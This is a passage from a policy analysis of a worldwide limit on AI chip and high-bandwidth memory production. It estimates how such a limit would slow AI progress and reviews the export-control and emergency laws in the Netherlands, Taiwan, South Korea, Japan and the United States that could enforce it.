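The prediction was wrong about the number of chips but mostly right about the shortage. Only about 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have HBM, and more than half of those depend on a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. All 1.5 million chips together will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That forecast depended on SMIC's yields improving as expected, but even if it was double the true figure, memory limited Huawei's production more than processors did.

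A worldwide production limit would be harder to get around by stockpiling or smuggling than the controls on China. Samsung had HBM to spare in 2024 because it had failed to win much business from Western AI chip makers. American designers now buy nearly all HBM, so they couldn't build up a two-year stockpile even with nine months' notice. There would also be much less to smuggle, because a production limit would cut output, while the controls on China left the factories running and only changed who could buy from them.

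A limit on HBM would take effect about as quickly as a limit on packaging. If memory makers stopped shipping finished stacks, sales of AI chips would start to fall after about eight weeks, plus however long designers' own inventories lasted. If memory makers only stopped starting new HBM wafers, sales would take longer to fall. Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the Ascend chip that uses it.

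### Ways around a limit

Chip designers could respond by using ordinary memory, older HBM, or processors that store data on the chip itself. Huawei has already tried the first two. The table applies the earlier example of a 100 GB model to four chips, using Epoch AI's figures for each.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB of HBM3E | 8 TB per second | 80 |
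| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB of HBM | 4 TB per second | 40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB, largely older HBM2E | 3.2 TB per second | 32 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably similar to phone memory | 1.6 TB per second | 16 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die, but the 950PR has no HBM and only 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers. A company with some HBM can therefore stretch its supply by splitting the work between two kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues consider ordinary memory types unsuitable for leading models that use modern reinforcement learning, or for serving large numbers of users.

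Ordinary memory is also scarce, so AI companies that switched to it would compete with phone and PC makers for supply. To prevent the switch, governments would have to limit a product that nearly every electronic device needs.

Designers could also put less HBM on each chip. Nvidia's H200 had 141 GB, about half as much as the B300, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is already cutting the memory planned for next year's flagship because of cost and supply. If governments halved HBM output, designers could in principle make as many chips as before with H200-sized memory. Large models would run more slowly on them, but AI companies would lose less than half of their computing power. A limit might therefore have to cut HBM output deeply to slow AI much.

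Older HBM would be a much better substitute than ordinary memory, but the same three companies make most of it. A limit set at the American threshold would cover HBM2E as well as the newest stacks. A limit on only the latest generation would be weak, because until about 2023 developers trained frontier models on Nvidia's A100, which used HBM2 and HBM2E. Newer models need far more compute, but developers could use more chips to get it.

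Some companies avoid HBM by putting memory on the processor. The WSE-3, a wafer-sized processor that Cerebras released in 2024, has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 21,000 TB per second, thousands of times the B300's. But on-chip memory has limited capacity. The 100 GB model would need three WSE-3s, or more than 400 of the first chip from Groq, another American company, which holds only 0.23 GB.

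On-chip memory also takes up leading-edge silicon. At $15 per GB, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 would come to more than 2 billion GB. Foundries made fewer than 4 million leading-edge wafers that year. If they had turned every one into a Cerebras processor, the wafers would have held less than a tenth as much memory. These processors can run trained models very quickly, but their on-chip memory couldn't replace HBM across the industry.

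No developer has publicly reported training a frontier model entirely without HBM. Switching chips can be difficult even when the new ones have HBM. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to Huawei's immature software. American companies that switched to unfamiliar chips would probably have similar problems, though they have more engineers and money to solve them. Better methods could reduce the need for bandwidth, and a limit on HBM would give researchers a strong reason to look for them.

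### What South Korea and the United States would lose

South Korea and the United States could together impose most of a limit on HBM production, since SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments would have some influence over its plants. China's memory makers could eventually undermine a limit, but in 2026 they make only enough HBM for a few hundred thousand Huawei chips.

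If South Korea acted alone, it could remove about four-fifths of the HBM supply, measured by revenue. Micron couldn't quickly make up the shortfall, since new memory plants take years to build, but it could charge much higher prices. South Korea would bear the cost while an American company profited, so Seoul would have good reason to insist that the United States join.

The memory makers might directly lose less revenue than HBM's fame suggests. 박 also gives TrendForce's estimates of third-quarter 2026 DRAM revenue, which were $72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK Hynix. By Bernstein's estimates, HBM brought in only 12% and 14% of those totals, respectively. SK Hynix's true share could be closer to 20%, because Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies had almost equal HBM sales in the second quarter, while Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix was well ahead.

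The companies could also use much of the same equipment to make ordinary DRAM, which is selling at very high prices. That would help makers of phones, PCs and game consoles, who have paid more for memory as suppliers moved production to HBM. A memory limit therefore has an advantage over a ban on lithography machines, which would make consumer electronics scarcer.

But AI companies also buy much of the ordinary memory. The big American cloud companies have been driving up prices with extra orders for server DRAM, and they would need fewer servers if they couldn't get AI chips. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending. That would be about a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion the country is on track to export in 2026. Even a call for a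 slowdown, which is far less than a production limit, has made investors nervous. On the Monday after Amodei made one in September, SK Hynix's shares fell 6.4%, Micron's 5.3% and Samsung's 4.1%, according to 樊 (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*.

A cap would cost the memory makers less than a ban, because customers who offer to pay for a supplier's factories would probably also pay much more for each stack if fewer were made. South Korean companies would collect most of the increase. Governments would have to order the cap, since the three suppliers would risk prosecution if they agreed on it among themselves. Samsung and Hynix both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices.

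The United States would lose relatively little through Micron, the smallest of the three suppliers. It would mainly lose the AI chips themselves, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and buy most of the HBM that goes into new chips. It would give up growth in an industry that its president calls essential to staying ahead of China, whereas South Korea would give up sales.

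Each government could use export records to partly check the other's compliance. Bernstein could estimate each company's HBM revenue from these records because Samsung and SK Hynix ship from different provinces. Its disagreement with Counterpoint shows that the method is too rough to catch small violations, but continued HBM exports at anything like the current scale would be hard to miss. Domestic sales wouldn't appear in the records, so inspectors would still need access to the stacking lines.

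## How much a production limit would slow AI

If every factory stopped making AI chips, developers would keep the chips they have and continue finding better ways to use them. By a rough calculation, AI would progress at 25–50% of its usual pace. Freezing output at today's level would slow it less, to perhaps 60–75% of the usual pace. Both estimates depend on how quickly algorithms would improve without more compute, which researchers dispute.

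### A simple model of the installed stock

The installed stock is all the AI chips already made and still usable. Next year's stock equals this year's, minus the chips owners retire, plus the chips factories make. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. About 16 million were probably running, assuming buyers take three months to install new chips.

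The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A rough check based on Huawei's output gives a similar figure. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are less than 4% of Nvidia's output, so Nvidia must be making more than 22 million. If Nvidia still accounts for about two-thirds of AI compute, the whole industry is adding at least 33 million this year, which would bring the stock to about 53 million.

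When output grows this quickly, most of the stock is new. Chips made in the past year account for about 60% of it, and chips made in the past two years for 84%. At steady growth, the stock equals the current annual rate of production divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. With a growth factor of 2.5, the world's stock of AI chips equals about 1.1 years of production at today's rate (1 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.1).

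The table shows how the stock would change under the trend and under four kinds of limit, if no chips failed.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 2.5S | 6.25S | 15.6S |
| Number of chips made each year frozen, but each chip improves | 2.2S | 4.0S | 7.0S |
| Compute made each year frozen | 1.9S | 2.8S | 3.7S |
| Compute made each year cut by half | 1.5S | 1.9S | 2.4S |
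| All production stops | S | S | S |

If all production stopped, after one year the world would have 40% of the compute it would otherwise have, and after three years about 6%. If governments froze output at its current rate, factories would keep adding about 90% of today's stock each year, and the stock would nearly quadruple in three years. On the current trend, that growth would take about 17 months.

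The table's second row shows why the unit used for a cap matters. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so a cap on the number of chips would leave nearly twice as much compute after three years as a cap on compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, divides the expected growth of the stock into 1.35 times a year from more efficient chips and 1.65 times from making more of them. Its efficiency figure is lower than Epoch AI's because it measures performance per area of silicon, and designers have also been putting more silicon into each chip. A cap on wafers would account for the larger chips but not the better designs, while a cap in H100-equivalents would account for both.

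### How long the trend would have lasted

A production limit would achieve less if growth would have slowed anyway. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has kept slowing since 2024. Those signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI doubts that frontier developers can keep quadrupling their compute every year once they use most of the world's supply, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

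If growth in output slowed to 1.5 times a year, the stock would reach 6.4S after three years instead of 15.6S. A complete stop in production would then leave the world with about a sixth of the compute it would otherwise have, rather than a sixteenth.

For the next year or so, though, developers will probably use every chip that factories can make. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in an advanced stage of construction across 40 campuses, all due in 2027. A data center draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it. If the owners filled these sites with chips like Nvidia's B300, which draws 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100s, they would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than all buyers combined had bought by the end of 2025.

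The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded in May that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI compute. A production limit would therefore slow that growth as soon as chip deliveries fell. If buildings or electricity were scarcer than chips, some of the chips it prevented would have sat unused in warehouses anyway.

### Chip failures and the pipeline

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its stock estimates, because sales have grown so fast that retirements hardly affect the total. If production stopped, the estimates would need to count them. There is no agreed figure for how long AI chips last, but if 10% failed each year, the stock after a complete stop would fall to about 0.73S in three years. If output were frozen instead, the stock would reach 3.1S, compared with 3.7S without failures. Failures would reduce the stock much less than the lost production would,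 partly because only about 6% of the stock is more than three years old.

Owners would also keep chips longer. They usually replace old chips because new ones do more work for the same money and electricity, but if production stopped completely, there would be no new ones. Epoch AI found that, among leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, the last frontier model trained on a chip appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. A production limit would probably lengthen that period.

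The stock of AI chips would keep growing for a while after a production limit, because chips already in production would still be sold. An order to stop packaging AI chips would take about two months to reduce sales, and sales in that time would add about 15% to the stock. An order to stop making new AI wafers would take about five months, and the stock would grow by 38%. Buyers would also finish installing the chips they had already received. Running compute is about 80% of the total sold, so it could still grow by about 70% after a ban on new AI wafers. Stopping ASML's machine sales would take much longer to affect the stock.

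### Moving existing chips to frontier development

Even if the total supply of AI chips stopped growing, the leading developers could get a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five of them used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
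| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the compute then running. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running freely available models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose posts and ads for social media.

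If the five companies took over everyone else's compute, they would have 2.6 times as much. They could also stop serving users and use that compute for research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. If the other four split theirs the same way, devoting every running chip to the five companies' research would give them about five times as much research compute, an increase the trend would produce in 1.8 years. Nobody would go that far, since it would mean shutting down ChatGPT and every other AI service. But going part of the way could keep research compute growing for a year or so after chip production stopped.

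Compute already goes to whoever will pay the most for it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI suspects that compute purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI caused most of that year's 30% rise in AI chip rental prices.

A shortage would also make it more expensive for developers to move chips from serving users to research. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the text that models write was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A limit would push prices up further, so developers that moved chips to research would give up more of the revenue they need to pay for them. Those that feared falling behind might accept the loss, while others might train less and sell more.

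### How much compute a large training run needs

Frontier training runs use a small part of the world's compute. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If training achieves a quarter of that, or 5 × 10^14, the run would need about 116,000 H100s for 100 days. That is 0.7% of the compute running at the end of 2025. The whole running stock could do the calculation in about 17 hours.

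Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two years of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would lead to a training run 25 times larger, which would need 2.9 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 6% of the stock at the end of 2026. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, so some may already be training at that scale.

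The obstacle to larger runs is more likely to be gathering enough chips in one place. Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 700,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, would take more than a year to do the larger run. Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and a halt in chip production would make further doublings harder. But developers could move chips between sites or spread a run over several of them. A production limit would therefore still allow at least a few more generations of larger models, including by anyone who broke an agreement, so enforcement is a separate problem.

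### Algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That rate is equivalent to 2.8 times as much compute each year. Analysts combine hardware and algorithmic gains into a measure called effective compute. A developer that doubles both its number of chips and the efficiency of its methods has four times as much effective compute.

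If these trends still hold, the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2.8, so effective compute grows about sevenfold. Stopping chip production would remove a little less than half of that growth, measured in doublings.

Prices have fallen much faster than this. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. These figures overstate what algorithms would contribute under a limit, because cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also lower prices. They also measure the cost of matching an old model, which falls fast once somebody has built a better one.

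Some recent gains come directly from new chips and would stop without them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew much faster than its raw compute, which rose 2.6 times. Li's measure counts memory and the connections between chips as well as calculations per second. Counting H100-equivalents, which measure raw compute, therefore probably understates how much a production limit would restrict the use of AI agents.

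### Whether research slows without new chips

The estimate of a little less than half assumes that researchers would keep improving algorithms at the same rate with a fixed amount of compute. They might not, because a chip shortage could limit the experiments they use to test ideas. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so small experiments aren't always enough. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

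*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can substitute for compute. In the paper's baseline model, a developer short of chips could make up for it with more researchers. In a second model, which accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as models do, it could not, because research needs both. The data cover only four companies, so they can't settle which model is right.

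AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. They run on the same scarce chips, so a limit on chips would also limit how many of them could run at once. But as each system needs less compute, a fixed stock of chips could support more of them. Epoch AI expects that companies could keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute, although it calls the growth of compute the key physical trend behind frontier progress.

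A simple calculation shows how much the dispute matters. At one extreme, research needs no extra compute, and algorithms keep improving 2.8 times a year, or 23 times over three years. At the other, algorithms improve only with the total compute ever used for experiments. To match the past trend, they would have to improve 2.8 times with each 2.5-fold increase in that total. If the compute used each year then stopped growing, the total would nearly quadruple in three years, and algorithms would improve 4.5 times.

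| After three years | Compute | Improvement in algorithms | Effective compute | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 15.6S | 23 times | 350 times today's | 36 months |
| Compute made each year frozen | 3.7S | 10 to 23 times | 37 to 85 times today's | 22 to 27 months |
| All production stops | S | 4.5 to 23 times | 4.5 to 23 times today's | 9 to 19 months |

Three years without new chips would therefore bring about as much progress as 9 to 19 months on trend, so reaching a given level of capability would take about two to four times as long. The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute. It also ignores chips in the pipeline and any shift of existing chips to research, both of which would reduce the delay. In a 2026 online debate about a hardware pause, one participant guessed that stopping all production of processors and GPUs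 would make dangerous AI take 1.3 to 3 times as long to arrive, which overlaps with this estimate. The participant also thought the chips already installed were probably enough to build superhuman AI.

### China as a test case

Chinese developers have worked with much less compute than American ones for years, so their results should show how much compute matters. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth. Epoch AI reported that in May 2025 China had 15% of the performance of large AI chip clusters and the United States had about three-quarters. The gap between individual sites is larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

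Chinese models are much less than two years behind the leading models. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

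Part of the explanation may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the benefit of the stronger model's research and training with a small fraction of the compute. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors. The official had an interest in blaming distillation, and people close to the developers had an interest in playing it down.

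There are other explanations besides copying outputs. Chinese developers can learn from published research which approaches worked elsewhere, so they run fewer failed experiments. They may also rent chips abroad, which aren't counted in China's share of world compute. Benchmarks probably make them look somewhat closer to American companies than they are, since those companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

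China's short lag is good evidence that a developer with a leader to follow can stay near the frontier using a small share of the compute. But under a production limit everyone would be short of chips and nobody would have a stronger model to distill, so the lag is weak evidence that the frontier would keep moving at the same speed. DeepSeek's chief executive has named chip restrictions as the company's main obstacle.

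Limited compute may also have held back the use of Chinese AI more than it held back its quality. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand from businesses could also explain this, but a company without enough chips can't serve many customers, however good its model is.

### The argument that chip policy matters little

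David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, has argued that control of chip production matters little, whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Manheim was writing about the rivalry between the United States and China, not a cap on world supply, but the reasoning applies to both. If AI soon becomes far more capable than people, the relevant chips already exist or are on order, because a new factory takes years to build. Policies on factories would matter over a decade, and not before 2028.

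If AI develops slowly, Manheim argued, chips will go wherever they earn the most. Export controls then work like a tax, raising prices and encouraging smuggling, but they can't keep chips away from determined buyers for long. A chip that is a quarter as efficient can still be worth running where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. The countries that gain the most would be those that make the best use of AI, just as the countries that gained the most from oil were those that built industries with it rather than those that pumped it.

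One critic, who works on chip export policy, replied that most plausible timelines lie between these two cases, and that controls could matter a lot between 2025 and 2035. A country with ten times its rival's compute could run ten times as many AI agents, even if their models were equally good. Imperfect controls can also help. Sanctions haven't stopped Russian oil exports, but they forced Russia to sell its oil for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price in 2024 and 2025.

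Another reply was that controls on chips begin to affect AI models after about two years and controls on chipmaking machines after about five, so even fairly short timelines leave room for policy. The oil industry also has no company as dominant as ASML or TSMC. Manheim agreed that export controls probably matter, but remained unconvinced about production policy and called the whole question very unclear.

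Manheim's point about short timelines is a strong objection to a ban on ASML's sales, which would take effect slowly, but a much weaker objection to a limit on packaging or memory. The argument from markets is weaker still against a worldwide limit, because outbidding other buyers doesn't increase the number of chips made. But frontier developers could probably outbid most other users for the chips that were made, so a limit might first make AI more expensive for small companies and researchers, while the most advanced projects continued.

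### The overhang objection

Opponents of a pause often warn that it would create an overhang, a stockpile of unused potential that developers could exploit all at once when the pause ends. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which favored reaching advanced AI sooner partly because there would then be less spare compute to make later progress sudden. Sudden progress would give people less time to find and fix safety problems.

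The objection is strong against a ban on large training runs that leaves chip production alone. If such a ban lasted three years and the trend in production continued, developers would have 15.6 times as much compute when it ended, along with three years of untested algorithms. They could jump to a much larger model in a single training run. Less compute might build up in practice, because companies that couldn't train new models would have less reason to buy chips. But they would still want chips to serve users, and that demand is already growing faster than supply.

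A production limit works differently because compute never piles up. Developers would also keep training, applying new algorithms as they found them. Suppose production stopped for three years and then resumed at the same number of chips per year, each about four times as powerful because design work had continued. Factories would add about 3.7S in the first year, taking the stock to 4.7S. On the uninterrupted trend, the stock would have reached 39S by then.

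Growth after the limit could still be faster than usual. AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so foundries could triple AI's share fairly quickly if memory and packaging kept up. The stock would then grow from S to about 12S in the first year after the limit ended, compared with the usual 2.5-fold increase. Finished but empty data centers would make it easier to install the chips. Governments could prevent much of this growth by raising the permitted output in steps, which would be easier with a few factories than with many developers who already own the chips.

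A production limit avoids the overhang only because it lets training continue, so AI would keep improving while the limit lasted. Governments that wanted a full halt would also have to ban large training runs. Combining the two would keep the stockpile of chips from growing, but new algorithms would still accumulate unless governments also restricted research on them.

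## Who has the legal power to order a limit

The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States can refuse to license exports that AI chip production depends on. The United States can also restrict many foreign products made with American technology. But legislators designed these powers to keep goods away from particular buyers, and officials now use them mostly against China. None of these governments has a law written to cap how many AI chips a factory makes, so officials would have to stretch their existing powers or ask a legislature for new ones.

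### Whether companies could act without an order

ASML could in theory stop selling EUV machines voluntarily, and no competitor could fill the gap. But it has tens of billions of euros in unfilled orders, and Reiners notes that it also has contracts to service machines it has already sold in China. Customers could sue for damages if ASML broke these contracts. A government order would largely solve this problem, because supply contracts commonly excuse a seller from delivering when the law forbids it.

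Shareholders would probably object too. Dutch law requires directors to serve the company as a whole, including its employees and business partners, so ASML's board would have more room to accept a limit than the board of Micron, a Delaware company whose directors must put stockholders first. ASML's shareholders could still try to remove its supervisory board. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC through its National Development Fund and has a seat on the board, which gives it some influence but not control.

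Competition law is a problem even for a company acting alone. In a 1978 case about Chiquita bananas, the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant supplier may not cut off a long-standing customer who places ordinary orders, unless it has a good justification. ASML is clearly dominant, and it has customers inside the EU, such as Intel's factory in Ireland. It could argue that the danger of AI justified a refusal, but no court has ruled on such an argument.

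Companies that agreed with each other to limit production would face a greater antitrust risk. American courts are especially unwilling to accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because low bids would endanger the public. European regulators have been a little more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. Makers of AI chips or memory would find it harder to show that a smaller supply benefited their customers.

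A government order gives companies much better protection. Two Chinese makers of vitamin C, sued in the United States for fixing prices and limiting exports, argued that Chinese law had required them to do so. An American appeals court accepted this in 2021 and threw out a judgment of about $147 million. If Seoul ordered Samsung and SK Hynix to cut HBM output, they would have a similar defense. The companies could lobby for an order or comply with one willingly, but a government would have to issue it.

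### What each government's law allows

| Government | Main export law | Could it cover sales to allies? | Power over goods sold at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU Dual-Use Regulation, plus a Dutch regulation from 2023 | Yes, for destinations outside the EU | A 1952 emergency law meant to secure supplies |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Yes | No law designed for a cap |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Yes | Emergency controls meant for shortages |
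| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Yes, though licensing is simpler for friendly countries | No law designed for a cap |
| United States | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, including some goods made abroad | Defense Production Act, on a disputed reading |

The gap in the last column matters less than it seems, because most of the products cross a border before anyone uses them. According to Tech Policy Press, less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so a Dutch export ban would leave the company with almost no customers. South Korean memory makers ship their HBM to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC sends most of its AI chips to foreign customers. For the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, an export ban would work almost as well as a production ban. The United States is the main exception, because most of the chips end up there.

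**The Netherlands.** The EU's Dual-Use Regulation controls exports of listed civilian goods with military uses, including EUV machines, and national governments issue the licenses. A general EU license lets companies send most listed goods to the United States, Japan, Britain and a few other countries without individual approval. It doesn't cover Taiwan or South Korea, so ASML already needs Dutch permission to send EUV machines to its largest customers. The Dutch government could refuse on grounds of foreign and security policy, but it would have to persuade a court that slowing AI counts. It would probably need a separate order to stop sales to Intel's American factories. EU trade rules let a member state limit exports to protect public security or human life.

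Servicing would be harder to control. The Dutch government could stop spare parts, software and technical data from leaving the country, but ASML's engineers in Taiwan work for a local subsidiary. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even when the companies could no longer legally sell those machines there.

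In 2025 the Dutch government also invoked an emergency law from 1952, the Goods Availability Act, to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It feared that know-how and production would leave Europe, and it suspended the order within two months. The law is meant to keep goods available, so using it to limit chip production would invite a legal challenge.

Taiwan requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods under its Foreign Trade Act, which also allows restrictions for national defense and other policy reasons. The government added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its representative office there, then suspended them within days. Taiwan can clearly restrict chip exports for political reasons, but it would be much more reluctant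 to restrict American buyers, because it depends on the United States for weapons and for help if China attacks.

South Korea's trade minister licenses exports of strategic goods under the Foreign Trade Act and can also restrict exports to protect human life, health and safety, wording that fits an AI pause better than most export laws do. The government can also intervene in production and sales during shortages. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it limited face mask makers to exporting 10% of their output, and soon banned most mask exports. A cap on HBM would use this kind of power for the opposite purpose, to create a shortage.

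Since July 2023, Japan has required licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rule applies to every destination, but exports to 42 friendly countries and territories, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, go through a simpler procedure. A Japanese government that wanted to limit AI chips could withdraw that procedure. The closest precedent for using control over chip supplies against a friendly country is from 2019, when Japan withdrew simpler licensing from South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labor. It began requiring individual licenses for three materials used in chips and displays, including the photoresist for EUV lithography. South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan kept approving shipments, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

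South Korea took that dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid export quotas but make an exception for national security. WTO panels read the exception narrowly in 2022, when they ruled against American steel tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings, and the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a country that lost a case over a chip limit could ignore the result.

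### How American law reaches foreign machines

ASML develops and builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. The American government has several ways to stop ASML from delivering a machine to a particular factory abroad.

The simplest option is to control the light source, which ASML's machines need to work. The light source leaves the United States as an ordinary export, so the Commerce Department can require a license and attach conditions on where the finished machine may go.

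The United States also claims authority over foreign machines that contain enough American parts. The usual threshold is 25% of the machine's value, but the Commerce Department can lower it for particular goods. In October 2023 the department lowered it to zero for lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under American authority.

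The Foreign Direct Product Rule goes further, because it doesn't require any American parts. A foreign product needs an American license if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose main equipment is, and it must be going to a destination or customer that the Commerce Department has restricted. The rule applies even if a Dutch company sells the product to a Taiwanese one and it never passes through the United States. Washington used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose factories use American equipment and whose customers use American design software.

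ASML would also find it hard to avoid the rule by moving production. A light source built in Eindhoven from the San Diego designs could still be a direct product of American technology. ASML would have to develop a new light source without those designs, which would probably take many years.

Foreign companies usually obey because they depend on access to the United States. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the rule could face fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology. American companies have little chance of overturning such controls in court, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review.

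The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US government to restrict exports to any country, not only adversaries. It permits controls that protect national security, advance American foreign policy or fulfill international obligations, so a treaty on AI would supply a clear legal basis. The government has already tried to ration chips worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, would have limited most countries to about 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips each at 15,800 units per chip. Eighteen close allies were exempt.

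Export law doesn't cover chips that Americans use at home. To limit the Nvidia chips imported from Taiwan, the president would need a different law, such as Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows limits on imports that threaten national security. Section 232 wouldn't cover chips made in Arizona, because they aren't imports. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs. Using it to stop a factory from making a legal product would be a much bigger step. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

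An American production limit would probably need a new act of Congress to survive in court. The act wouldn't have to regulate factories abroad, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips, and stopping them from ordering more would leave TSMC's AI lines with few customers.

### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports several times, each time after pressure from Washington. In 2018, the government approved a license to export EUV machines to China, and the Dutch prime minister gave Huawei an award for its contribution to the country's economy (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*).

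American officials began lobbying against the license almost immediately, and defense officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The license expired on June 30, 2019, before ASML had shipped any EUV machines to China. The Dutch government, which had approved the sale little more than a year earlier, didn't renew it. Tech Policy Press dates that decision to after Prime Minister Mark Rutte's 2019 visit to the White House.

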